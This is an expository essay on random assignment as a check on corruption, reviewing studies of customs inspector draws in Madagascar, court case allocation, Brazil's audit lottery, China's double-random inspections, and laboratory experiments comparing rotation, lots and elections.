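Nobody knows how often jurors take bribes. A juror who refuses may report the offer, but when a juror accepts, both sides have good reason to keep quiet. If bribers approached 100 jurors, five accepted and half of the rest went to the police, the courts would learn of about 47 refusals and perhaps no successful bribes. Pape's bribe became known only when a senior member of the Gambino family began to cooperate with the government, and a court convicted Pape in 1992, five years after the trial.

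The share of juries that deadlock gives a rough upper limit on how often bribed jurors cause a deadlock. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002), in *Are Hung Juries a Problem?*, found that juries failed to agree in about 6% of felony trials in several large American counties. Weak evidence and honest disagreement explain many of those deadlocks, so bought ones must be considerably rarer. That does not show that few jurors would accept a bribe, because most defendants could not afford to offer one, and the few who could might be put off by the penalties. The 5% in the calculation above is only an illustration.

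### Swedish lay judges

In Swedish district courts, a professional judge normally sits with three elected lay judges. Each has one vote and a tie goes to the defendant, so two votes are enough for an acquittal. Political parties nominate the lay judges, and municipal councils elect them for four years, which is long enough for others to get to know them.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019) studied this system in *Politics in the Courtroom*, looking for political bias rather than bribery. The district court in Gothenburg assigned its lay judges to cases at random, so defendants who faced a given party's nominee should have been similar to those who did not, and a consistent difference in verdicts could be attributed to the lay judges. Defendants who were young or had Arabic-sounding names were substantially more likely to be convicted if the court included a nominee of the Sweden Democrats,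 a nationalist party. A Left Party nominee made conviction more likely when the victim was a woman. Lay judges from both parties also moved their more centrist colleagues' votes towards their own positions.

Random assignment could not remove the influence of the political parties that had filled the pool. A jury drawn from the general public has biases too. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), an earlier study by the same three economists of felony trials in two Florida counties, found that juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the day's pool included at least one Black person. In both places the defendant's chances depended on the random draw. A Swedish party can shift those chances for four years by changing its nominees, but no party in Florida could decide who turned up for jury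 service.

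## Customs, courts and audits: random assignment of inspectors and targets

The Gothenburg court assigned its lay judges to cases by lot. Customs agencies also assign inspectors at random, usually through software. More than 100 of them run ASYCUDA, a clearance system from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD. By default, ASYCUDA assigns import declarations to inspectors at random, with some allowance for workload. An importer who cannot tell in advance which inspector will handle a shipment does not know whom to bribe.

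At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, some brokers got round the random assignment of inspectors by corrupting the draw. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) used the port's records for 2015 to 2018, which the head of customs had agreed to share, to work out how they did it.

About 16 inspectors worked at the port in an average year, and each oversaw about $17 million in taxes, or 1.3% of the country's total. An inspector earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times GDP per head, plus a share of any fines. In a national survey of inspectors, only 6% said anyone punished unethical conduct. Importers dealt with inspectors through licensed brokers, about 46 of whom did regular business in any half-year. Many brokers had worked in customs or hired people who had, and in a small town the two groups often met socially.

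A broker registers a declaration in the computer system, and GasyNet, a private contractor, scores it for risk. The software assigns it to whichever logged-in inspector has the fewest files waiting. Fast inspectors therefore get more work than slow ones, but no inspector should get an unusual share of any one broker's files. The inspector checks the papers, may open the container, and decides how much tax is due. The port manager can reassign a file if an inspector is absent, and did so for 6% of declarations.

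### A test for excess pairing

Chalendard and colleagues compared the share of a broker's declarations that each inspector handled with that inspector's share of all declarations at the port. They called the difference the excess interaction share.

Suppose ten equally fast inspectors work at a port and a broker registers 100 declarations in half a year. Each inspector should get about ten of them. The number each inspector gets follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of bribed members on a panel.

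| Declarations out of 100 that go to one inspector | Excess interaction share | Chance of at least this many in an honest draw |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 points | 1 in 14 |
| 18 | 8 points | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 10 points | 1 in 500 |
| 25 | 15 points | 1 in 77,000 |

An investigator who treated 18 as suspicious would accuse some innocent people. Ten inspectors and 46 such brokers make 460 pairs, and four or five would reach 18 by chance every half-year. A corrupt inspector and broker could also stay below the threshold by arranging only five extra files each half-year. But after two years, the inspector would have handled 60 of the broker's 400 declarations instead of about 40, which would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

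Inspectors work at different speeds, which the researchers could only estimate, so they simulated 1,000 plausible sets of speeds and, for each set, 10,000 random draws. An inspector and a broker counted as a suspicious pair only if the inspector was assigned the broker's declarations more often than in 99% of the draws, under at least 99% of the sets of speeds. By this standard, 10.3% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017 involved a suspicious pair.

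They also ran the test on declarations that nobody had much reason to steer. It flagged none of the tax-exempt imports and only 1% of imports by trusted traders, whose goods skip inspection. This suggests that most of the 10.3% is not due to chance.

Like the test that Belloc and colleagues applied to Florence, this one cannot by itself distinguish a rigged draw from a doctored list, because the software kept no log of which inspectors were connected when. More seriously, it would miss corruption in which every inspector took bribes at the same price. Brokers would then have no reason to prefer one inspector over another, so the draw would look honest even if every declaration were corrupt.

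### From odd pairings to lost taxes

A broker and an inspector might meet too often for innocent reasons, so the researchers also examined the declarations and how inspectors handled them. Declarations from pairs with more excess interaction had higher risk scores, higher tax rates and suspiciously low declared prices. Half of the declarations from suspicious pairs had a potential tax bill above $20,000, compared with a quarter of the others.

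Inspectors should have examined such files more closely, but for every ten points of excess interaction, they cleared a declaration about four hours faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to report fraud. The average rate of reported fraud was 8%. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how well the two people knew each other, how busy the inspector was, and whether some inspectors were worse at judging certain goods.

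Most of the manipulation took place in the IT department. The software's assignments were skewed before the port manager touched them, and his reassignments made the skew worse. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, though it is normally used for only a few major changes a year. The auditor also saw "suspiciously long queues" outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors. One inspector complained of never getting the good declarations.

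The researchers did not observe any bribes directly, but they infer that brokers paid IT staff or the manager to assign them a particular inspector, then shared the tax savings with that inspector. To arrange a deal in advance under an honest draw, a broker would have had to bribe all 16 or so inspectors, whereas a rigged draw required bribing only one inspector and whoever controlled the software.

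The average tax paid on a declaration from a suspicious pair was $11,423, and it would have been about $2,962 (26%) higher without the scheme. Since about one declaration in ten came from such a pair, and the average tax across all declarations was $10,446, the port's total revenue would have been about 3% higher. This estimate excludes losses from outside the scheme, such as any from bribes to inspectors who were properly assigned their files.

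Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year. Anyone who judged inspectors by the tax they collected would probably have praised them, because the inspectors with the most excess interaction also collected more than average per declaration. They received the most valuable shipments, so they could leave a good deal of tax uncollected and still look productive.

### Handing the draw to an outsider

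After seeing early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors, suspended the head of IT and put GasyNet in charge of the draw. GasyNet began using its own software on 18 November 2017, and excess pairing then fell almost to zero.

The manipulation resumed about four months later. Customs staff could not change GasyNet's draw, but their own system had to notify GasyNet of each new declaration, and they had found a way to switch off the notifications for short periods. A broker who knew when to register could have his file assigned in the old way. GasyNet never received 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%. Some of these probably belonged to honest brokers who happened to register while the notifications were off.

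GasyNet discovered the gap by comparing the declarations it had assigned each day with those that had cleared customs. This check needs no statistics and would catch even a single missing file. The withheld files tended to go to the same inspectors whom their brokers had favoured before the reform. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that withheld files from suspicious inspector-broker pairs would have yielded more than twice as much tax without the scheme. Among the files GasyNet did assign, excess pairing stayed rare and was not linked to lenient treatment.

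The port's tax revenue rose in the first months after the reform, but the gains did not last. The authorities eventually stopped the manipulation with better IT infrastructure. The researchers warn against reading too much into the revenue figures, since the reform was not an experiment. But the disappearance and return of the suspicious pairs is hard to explain any other way.

### Case assignment in courts

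Chalendard and colleagues cite a 2020 World Bank count of 162 countries that had adopted random assignment of cases to judges as a protection against corruption. The count covers rules, which court staff do not always follow.

In Romania, software was supposed to stop people from interfering with the distribution of cases among judges. The reporter Mogoş (2010), writing for the anti-corruption organisation Global Integrity, described clear evidence of manipulation. Mogoş's account begins in 2008 and describes repeated setbacks and a judiciary that showed little interest in working with the software. Judges who benefit from choosing their cases, or whose court president does, have no reason to help install a system that takes the choice away.

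Georgia tried assigning cases to judges at random in one city court and then, from the end of 2017, extended this to all three levels of its ordinary courts. Social Justice Center's *Electronic System of Case Distribution in Courts* calls this one of the essential positive changes in a wave of judicial reform, but also devotes a section to the risks of people influencing the system. Georgian Democracy Initiative, another Georgian group, says the software should record every action it takes, the random number it generates, and how many cases each judge has received. Investigators should be able to extract the record.

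Such a log exposes some kinds of cheating. If a clerk dislikes the first result and runs the draw again, the log will contain two random numbers for one case. If the log also covers the filing of each case, an investigator can do what GasyNet did and look for cases that never entered the draw. But the software can accurately record a fair draw from a manipulated list of judges. Suppose one of a court's eight judges is corrupt. A litigant has a one in eight chance of getting that judge, but the chance rises to one in two if the court president first marks six of the others as absent.

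A litigant may not need help from inside the court to get a friendly judge. If the rules allow it, he can file a claim, withdraw it when he gets the wrong judge, and file it again. With one friendly judge among eight, he has a 49% chance of drawing that judge within five attempts. A court can prevent this by sending a refiled claim back to the judge who had it first.

Random assignment also has drawbacks. In a study of Chinese courts, Zuo found that it kept experienced judges from handling the more complex cases, whereas assignment by machine learning continued to match the two. The legal scholar Samaha objects on more philosophical grounds that if judges disagree about the law, a lottery among them decides some cases by chance, yet the legal system condemns any judge who openly decides a case by flipping a coin. Samaha still thinks random assignment can be justified by its consequences.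 For bribery in particular, random assignment clearly differs from a coin flip, because the assigned judge must still give reasons that a higher court can check.

Random assignment does not remove corrupt judges from the pool, but it can make them easier to study. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse (2024), in *Corruption and Property Rights*, used declarations of income and assets to estimate how corrupt each of 366 commercial judges in and around Moscow was. These judges had received more than 400,000 cases by random assignment. A judge who chooses cases can blame strange verdicts on strange cases, but this excuse is much weaker when every judge gets a similar mix.

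### When a small chance of inspection is enough

An agency that cannot inspect everyone can also draw whom to inspect. Consider an official who stands to gain G by stealing. Suppose that the chance of an audit is p, that an audit of a thief leads to punishment with probability s, and that the punishment costs the thief F. An official who cares only about the average outcome will stay honest if

p × s × F > G

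If every audit leads to punishment, s is 1 and the chance of an audit times the penalty must exceed the gain. Otherwise the penalty has to be larger. For a gain of 100,000 reais, a 5% chance of an audit and a 50% chance of punishment after an audit, the penalty would have to exceed 4 million reais. If the chance of an audit rose to 25%, it would have to exceed only 800,000.

Suppose an agency can audit 50 of 1,000 towns a year and always punishes the guilty officials it audits. If it publishes a timetable, officials in those 50 towns behave well and officials in the other 950 know they are safe. If it draws the 50 by lot, every town faces a 5% risk of an audit. This deters officials in all 1,000 towns if the penalty is more than 20 times the gain, but if the penalty is only ten times the gain, it deters none of them and is worse than the timetable.

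The agency can still do better than the timetable by shrinking the pool. If it announces that it will draw its 50 audits from a named group of 400 towns, each of those towns faces a 12.5% risk, and a penalty of ten times the gain deters all 400. Real officials differ in what they can steal and how much they fear prison, so deterrence would change more gradually, but the agency must still choose between spreading audits thinly and concentrating them.

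The effect of audits can also fade when their timing is predictable. Puerto Rico audits its municipalities on a schedule that mayors can foresee. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) cites research that found an audit just before an election cut corruption there by about 67%, but the difference had disappeared by the next audit.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It used the national lottery's machines, and television stations broadcast the results. Most draws picked 60 municipalities, state by state, from those below a population limit that eventually reached 500,000. By February 2015 the CGU had held 40 draws and audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

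Headquarters also drew by lot which government projects to examine in each municipality. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two to go through the accounts, inspect building works and visit residents. The auditors could not add or drop projects on their own authority. They had won their jobs in competitive examinations, earned good salaries and worked in teams, which made them harder to bribe once a mayor knew they were coming. Their reports went to prosecutors, the police and the local council, and the CGU published them online.

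Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, first checked whether the lottery was fair. In an honest draw, municipalities that had been drawn for audit before should look much like those that had not. Only one of 15 characteristics differed between the two groups at the 10 percent significance level, and an honest draw would produce one or two such differences on average. This test is useful when, unlike in Madagascar, there are no repeated pairings to count, though it would miss a favour to a single mayor.

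Auditors found about 8% less corruption, measured by the number of serious irregularities, in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not. An earlier audit also made a later police crackdown or conviction of the mayor 20% more likely.

In a fair lottery, a past audit does not change the chance of another. Avis and colleagues think past audits still mattered because mayors did not know the true risk. The average chance of being audited was 1.3% in a single draw, but the number of draws varied from one to seven a year with the federal budget. Over a four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Mayors who had seen auditors at work apparently concluded that they were likely to come again.

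The effect of audits on neighbouring municipalities supports this explanation. In places with local media to spread the news, each additional audit of a neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5%. Avis and colleagues repeat a story from an activist's blog about two towns in Maranhão state. In 2010 the radio announced that police had arrested the mayor of Satubinha after an audit, and people saw the mayor of nearby São Bento leaving in a small plane.

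The 8% does not measure the effect of having a lottery, because the municipalities without an earlier audit were also subject to it. To measure the effect of audit risk itself, Zamboni and Litschig worked with the CGU to change it in May 2009. A public draw picked 120 municipalities, and the CGU wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The 120 municipalities therefore faced a 25% audit risk for the year, compared with about 5% in the rest of the country.

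In the low-risk group, 18% of the audited money went through purchases with signs of corruption. The higher risk reduced this share by about 10 percentage points, and it reduced the share of purchases with such signs by about 15 points from 32%. Nearly all of the improvement came from purchases in which officials could limit who was allowed to bid. Open auctions were less corrupt to begin with and did not change. The estimates are imprecise because only 30 high-risk municipalities were audited. Even in the larger of the study's two samples, the fall in the share of money could be anywhere from 4 to 17 points.

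Clinics did not improve, although they had plenty of room to. About half of households said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month, and 63% said that the local health post was often closed when it should have been open. The condition for deterrence may explain why the threat failed there. A nurse who stays at home can always dispute what patients say and risks only dismissal, whereas a purchasing officer who rigs a tender leaves documents that a court can use and risks prison. If s and F are both close to zero, multiplying p by five has very little effect.

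Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that officials shifted their stealing to money the CGU does not audit, or delayed it until the year was over. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that Brazil's audits helped remove corrupt politicians but did little to improve the conduct of bureaucrats, except that management improved for about four years in very corrupt municipalities.

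### Certain audits and selective ones

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road. The normal chance of a government audit was about 4%, but Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much material the builders had used, and compared the true cost with what each village had reported.

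Villages reported spending about 24% more than the engineers could account for. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this gap by eight percentage points, but nearly 20% was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare, although the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Project officials facing an audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, perhaps because auditors would find that harder to object to.

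The Brazilian experiment reduced losses more than Olken's for each point of added audit risk. Zamboni and Litschig estimate that officials waste or steal about 40% of the money in a corrupt purchase, so the 10-point fall they found corresponds to perhaps 4% of spending, for a 20-point increase in audit risk. Olken found an 8-point fall for a 96-point increase. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but the comparison fits the idea that heavier and more likely punishment accounts for much of the effect of audits. Avis and colleagues likewise attribute 72% of the reduction they found to fear of legal consequences.

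The checks auditors run can also distort officials' behaviour. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that Chilean auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and detected twice as many infractions. Officials responded by holding fewer auctions. Choosing targets by lot would not solve this, because the audit checklist would still contain more checks for auctions.

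Choosing targets at random also has a drawback, because inspectors often know who the worst offenders are. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in which an Indian state regulator raised inspections to the legal minimum for a random set of industrial plants. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation, yet the regulator found no more extreme polluters. Its staff had apparently been visiting the right plants already. The same discretion would let them leave a friend's plant alone, so an agency has to decide whether favoritism or the loss of inspectors' knowledge is the bigger problem.

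### China's double draw

Under China's "double random" rule, officials randomly draw both the firms to inspect and the inspectors who will visit them, then publish the results. According to China's State Council, Premier Li Keqiang first saw the method in 2014 at a customs office in Tianjin. A 2019 State Council circular extended it in principle to all administrative inspections. China Daily reported that the reasons included reducing corruption and sparing businesses from constant visits.

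Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of being inspected each year, and the inspector is drawn at random from a list of 40. Any given inspector will visit the firm about once in 800 years, so paying one of them a retainer is pointless. If only the firm is chosen at random and the district always sends the same inspector, he will visit about once in 20 years and knows that he will be the one sent. Even when both are drawn at random, the firm can still offer a bribe to whoever turns up.

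The rules from Shanghai Municipal People's Government (2024) show how much discretion remains around the draw. Departments keep one list of firms and another of inspectors, sorted by qualification. They inspect firms with bad records more often and firms with good ones less often, and for matters such as safety they may inspect as large a share as they like. Weighting the draw this way uses some of the information that a plain lottery ignores, but it also gives firms a reason to pay for a better credit rating. Officials must publish the results within 20 working days, and they can act on a complaint at once, without a draw.

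The exception for complaints is hard to avoid, since a food inspector should not have to wait for a random draw before responding to a report of poisoning. But an official who wants to pressure a firm needs only a complaint to justify inspecting it. The double draw evidently did not end such abusive inspections. In January 2025 the State Council still had to issue new guidelines against rampant and disruptive inspections, according to Caixin Global's *Tame Rogue Inspections to Let Businesses Thrive* (2025).

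A national campaign followed in March 2025. Yang (2026), in *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises*, reports that inspections then fell by 34% in a year while the rate at which they uncovered problems rose. The authorities also dealt with more than 66,000 tip-offs about abusive enforcement and helped companies recover 30.7 billion yuan. The higher rate suggests that inspectors dropped many pointless visits, but it is weak evidence of the lottery's effect because better targeting would also raise it.

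City governments in China used to run their own air-quality monitoring stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors to improve the readings. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms and paid them itself. Local officials did not control which firm their city got. The central government assigned the cities by tender, not by lot, but *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) found no link between a city's characteristics and its firm, so in this respect the result resembled a random draw.

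The cities then tried to win over their monitoring firms by giving them contracts for other work. The chance that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a firm received one, its stations reported cleaner air, though satellite data showed no change, and the city took less action against polluters near the stations. This happened only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

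Each firm kept its cities for three years, which gave both sides time to collude. A lottery with three-year terms would have given them just as much time. More frequent draws might have helped, and laboratory studies have tested whether changing partners prevents collusion. The government could also have barred the firms from taking other contracts in the cities they monitored, though Fisman and colleagues suspect that this would have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

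## Experiments comparing lots, rotation and elections

In June 1998 the German federal government told its departments to rotate staff regularly in posts exposed to corruption. Rotation is expensive because officials have to keep learning new jobs, and there was little evidence that it worked. Governments tend to introduce it after a scandal, when everyone is more careful anyway, and nobody can count the bribes before or after. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) therefore tested it in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, where every bribe was recorded.

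Earlier evidence did not settle how much bribery depends on a lasting relationship. Cities bidding for the Olympic Games have bribed committee members they would never deal with again, so such a relationship isn't strictly necessary. In experiments on paying into a common fund, some researchers found that people cooperated more in lasting groups than with changing partners, some found no difference, and one found that they cooperated less.

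### A bribery game with fixed and changing partners

In Abbink's game, half the participants play firms and half play officials. The instructions never mention bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm can offer its official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer costs the firm another 2 talers, even if the official refuses. If she accepts, the experimenter triples the money before passing it to her.

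The official then makes an honest or a corrupt decision. An honest decision pays the firm and the official 36 talers each. A corrupt one pays the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe also carries a 0.3% risk that both players lose all their earnings and have to stop playing, which adds up to about 9% for a pair that bribes in all 30 rounds.

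If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official makes the corrupt decision, both end the round with 48 talers. Each gains 12 compared with honest play, and everyone else together loses 48. But once the official has the bribe, she would earn 54 by making the honest decision, which would leave the firm with 28. A firm that expects this will offer nothing. If the two will meet again, though, cheating the firm earns her 6 extra talers once and may cost her 12 in every later round.

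Abbink and two colleagues had already run the game with 18 fixed pairs. For the new sessions, he recruited 54 other students and redrew the pairs at random every round.

| | Fixed pairs | Pairs redrawn every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

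Bribes fell by 44% and corrupt decisions by two-thirds. Officials were no more likely to refuse a bribe than before, but they were less likely to do anything in return for it. This held for almost every size of bribe, so smaller offers do not fully explain the drop in corrupt decisions.

Firms also could no longer reward a helpful official. With a fixed partner, a firm offered on average 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one. With changing partners, the difference was only 1.20 talers. Some difference probably remained because firms took one official's behaviour as a sign of what to expect from the next.

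Abbink secretly divided each session into groups of three firms and three officials, which gave him nine independent groups to compare. A firm therefore met the same official again about one time in three but could not tell when, whereas customs brokers in a small port would recognise the inspector. The design also combines rotation with randomness. Abbink did not test a published timetable, which would also break up relationships but would let firms know whom to approach next. Nobody in the laboratory could tamper with the draw in the way customs staff did in Madagascar.

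### Later rotation experiments

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) compared staff rotation in the two countries. In both, officials who had taken a bribe returned the favour less often when they were dealing with strangers. German firms seem to have expected this, since they bribed less often and offered less, but the effect among Chinese firms was not significant. Measuring only how often firms tried to bribe would therefore miss much of rotation's effect in China.

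Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and so made fewer harmful decisions. In Abbink's game, rotation reduced bribe offers but not officials' readiness to accept them. The commitment probably explains the difference, because officials who can take a bribe and do nothing in return have little reason to refuse it, whereas committed officials must decide whether the bribe is worth the favour before accepting it.

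Oddly, firms kept offering bribes that officials rarely accepted. Fišar and colleagues say this is consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the option that pays best but sometimes make mistakes, especially ones that cost them little. Under this model, firms will make many offers if a refusal costs them little.

One experiment contradicts the others. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool*, a Czech study from 2014, modified Abbink's game to test whether the time between rotations mattered. The interval made no difference, and there was less bribery without rotation than with it. Because the rules were different, this isn't strictly a failed replication, but it suggests that the benefits of rotation depend on details of the game that nobody has yet identified.

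Many organisations rely instead on the "four eyes principle", under which no official decides alone. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when receiving them. This is a reason for caution about the panel calculations in earlier sections, which assume that honest members stay honest when they serve with dishonest ones.

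### Leaders chosen by a die

Rotation changes whom an official deals with, while lots and elections determine who holds office. In the most direct laboratory test, people chosen by lot behaved worse in office than people who won an election.

Corazzini, Kube and colleagues, in *Elections and Deceptions*, divided 210 students at Bonn into groups of two candidates and five voters. The winner received 30 tokens as pay and could share another 450, worth €18, with the voters or keep them. Before the vote, each candidate promised an amount and could add a short message. Each group played once, anonymously, so breaking a promise could not harm a leader's reputation or chance of re-election.

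The researchers ran three versions with ten groups each. In the first, candidates made promises and a vote decided the winner. In the second, candidates still made promises, but the researchers chose the winner by rolling a large die in front of everyone. The third had a vote but no promises.

| How the leader was chosen | Average promise | Tokens shared | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election with a campaign | 325 | 197 | 44% |
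| Die, after promises | 165 | 76 | 17% |
| Election without a campaign | none | 41 | 9% |

The gap between 197 and 76 tokens is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 candidates in each version. The gap between 76 and 41 could easily be chance, so a vote without a campaign helped the voters no more than the die did.

Candidates kept their promises about equally well in the two versions that allowed promises, sharing on average roughly 60% of what they had promised. But candidates facing an election promised twice as much, because they had a rival to outbid. Most people seem to dislike breaking their word completely, even when nobody can punish them for it. Once Corazzini and colleagues controlled for the size of the promise, the advantage of elections over the die shrank from 121 tokens to 57 and was no longer statistically significant.

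Leaders also shared more when they had more support. Before learning the result, candidates said how much they would share at each level of support. In the elections with campaigns, they gave 151 tokens on average if three of the five voters backed them and 247 if all five did. When the die set the level of support, the amounts were 63 and 88. In a follow-up with 220 people, leaders decided after hearing the result, and those who had won unanimously shared 38% more than those who had won two votes out of three.

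Landa and Pevnick object that selection by lot gives up the discipline of re-election. The experiment had no re-election, and people chosen by lot still did worse than those elected, so limiting elected politicians to one term would not necessarily make them behave like people chosen by lot. Asking everyone in the pool for a promise would not close the gap either, because people promise less when they have no rival. Having everyone take the same oath might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

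### Elections and embezzlement in Burkina Faso

Bonn students are unusual voters. *Elections and Embezzlement* (Lierl 2017) reports a much larger experiment with 2,360 adults from 118 rural municipalities in Burkina Faso, most of them sampled at random from village census lists. Only 16% had ever been to school, so the instructions came as videos in nine local languages. The participants formed 472 groups of five, with each member from a different village.

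Each person first proposed in private how to split 5,000 CFA francs (about $10) between themselves and the group. This showed how they behaved when nobody could react. The group then had ten minutes to discuss who should control a larger sum. The members learned only after the discussion whether they would choose that person by election or by lot.

The leader divided 10,000 francs between a personal pile and one for the whole group. In about half the groups, everyone then learned the size of the fund, while in the others only the leader knew. The other four members each had 1,000 francs to spend on rewarding or punishing the leader. Every 100 francs a member spent on punishment took 300 from the leader.

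When the size of the fund was public, elected leaders kept six to eight percentage points less of the fund than leaders chosen by lot, depending on how Lierl weighted the sample. This difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the size was secret, the difference was about three points, which could be due to chance.

Lierl attributes the effect of elections partly to whom the voters picked. Election winners had been more generous in the private task than people in the groups that used the lot, although the voters had known them for only ten minutes. Generous candidates had only a small advantage. Those who had proposed keeping all the money received about five percentage points less of the vote than those who had proposed sharing all of it, compared with an average vote share of 40%. The statistical evidence for this gap is weak.

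Elections also made people more willing to punish. When the amounts were public, group members paid to punish elected leaders more harshly than leaders chosen by lot who had taken the same share, at least for the most common amounts, even though they gained nothing by it. Lierl's explanation is that people who have voted for someone feel they have entrusted that person with the money, and so hold them to a stricter standard. Group members are unlikely to have thought the elected leaders got the job unfairly, since 94% called the election fair and 91% called the lot fair.

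The third effect favours the lot, because members trusted elected leaders too much when the fund was secret. Members whose leader was chosen by lot expected to lose a little over a third of the money, which was about right. Those with an elected leader expected to lose about eight percentage points less, but lost only about three points less. An elected treasurer can exploit that trust if the accounts are secret, so the case for elections here depends heavily on publishing them.

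Field studies comparing elected and appointed leaders have less clear results. Lierl cites one from Indonesia that found no difference in embezzlement, and one from Afghanistan in which elected councils reduced embezzlement when they had sole authority, but it rose when they shared power with traditional leaders.

### Leaders who win a contest

Many officials and most company heads get their jobs by outperforming other candidates, not by winning votes. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues suspected that winning a contest encourages overconfident people to abuse their position, and that a reminder of luck's role might restrain them.

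They took their remedy from the University of Basel, where powerful families had corrupted the appointment of professors. Under a law of 1718, if more than three candidates were eligible, the university divided its professors by lot into three colleges. Each college proposed one candidate by secret vote, and the university then chose one of the three by lot.

In the experiment, 864 students in Zurich formed 144 groups of six and answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the best scorer became leader. In another third, the researchers drew the leader by lot from all six members, and in the rest they drew from the top three scorers.

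The leader then chose how to pay the group. The fairest option gave everyone 210 points, and the next gave the leader 220 and each follower 190. The two selfish options gave the leader 270 and each follower 130, or the leader 370 (about $41) and each follower 10. A leader who chose the last option over the first gained 160 points, while the followers together lost 1,000.

The researchers also asked leaders to guess their own quiz scores and classified those who guessed too high as overconfident. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the counts and percentages that Berger and colleagues report.

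| How the leader was chosen | Overconfident leaders who chose a selfish option | Other leaders who did | All leaders who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

The overconfident leaders behaved as predicted. About 39% of those who had won a contest made a selfish choice, compared with 12% of those drawn by lot from the top three. A statistical model that accounts for each leader's degree of overconfidence gives rates of selfish choice of 42.3% for the contest, 32.4% for the plain lot and 10.2% for the lot among the top three.

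Leaders who were not overconfident, by contrast, were most selfish after a draw among the top three and least selfish after a contest, which nearly cancels out the effect on overconfident leaders. Berger and colleagues say the leaders who were not overconfident fall outside their research question, which is about hubris. But an organisation that wants less abuse of power cares about all its leaders, and on these figures it would get about the same amount whichever method it used.

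Another difficulty is that leaders guessed their scores after hearing that they had been appointed, so winning the contest may itself have raised their guesses. The method of selection could therefore have affected who counted as overconfident.

The researchers asked 168 other students what a leader should receive, to check whether some contest winners chose selfishly because people generally thought they had earned more. Only 7% of those who heard about the contest considered either selfish option appropriate.

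Drawing lots among the top three also produced less competent leaders than the contest did. Contest winners had answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for leaders drawn from the top three. Leaders drawn from all six averaged 11.8, which was by chance higher than the average of about 9.5 for all participants.

### Why the results can all be true

In Abbink's game, a firm needed an official it could trust to keep a bargain, and changing partners undermined that trust. The leaders in the other three experiments didn't need a partner, because they could keep the money they controlled. A lottery doesn't prevent that, and rotation does so only if the next person in the job checks the accounts.

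Those three experiments also leave out the main danger that lots are supposed to prevent. Nobody could buy votes or pay for an appointment, and no outsider stood to gain from the result. The researchers recruited the participants, so no interested party controlled the list of names. In these conditions, choosing by lot gives up the useful effects of campaigns and voting for very little in return. Lierl acknowledges that corrupt politicians outside the experiment might overcome their disadvantage by buying votes, as candidates in Glarus did for centuries. Lierl also mentions that policymakers in Sierra Leone have tried choosing people at random to stop village chiefs from capturing development grants. Those chiefs already held power before anyone was chosen, and a short experiment among strangers cannot reproduce that.

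The Bonn figures allow a rough estimate of how common bought elections would have to be before voters were better off with a lot. Suppose that a leader who has bought the election shares nothing, an honestly elected one shares 197 tokens, and one chosen by an honest die shares 76. If a fraction x of elections is bought, voters can expect

197 × (1 − x)

tokens. This falls below 76 when x is more than about 61%. But a bribed official can do more harm than keeping the budget, as the corrupt decision in Abbink's game did. If each bought election cost the voters another 200 tokens, the lot would come out ahead once about 30% of elections were bought.

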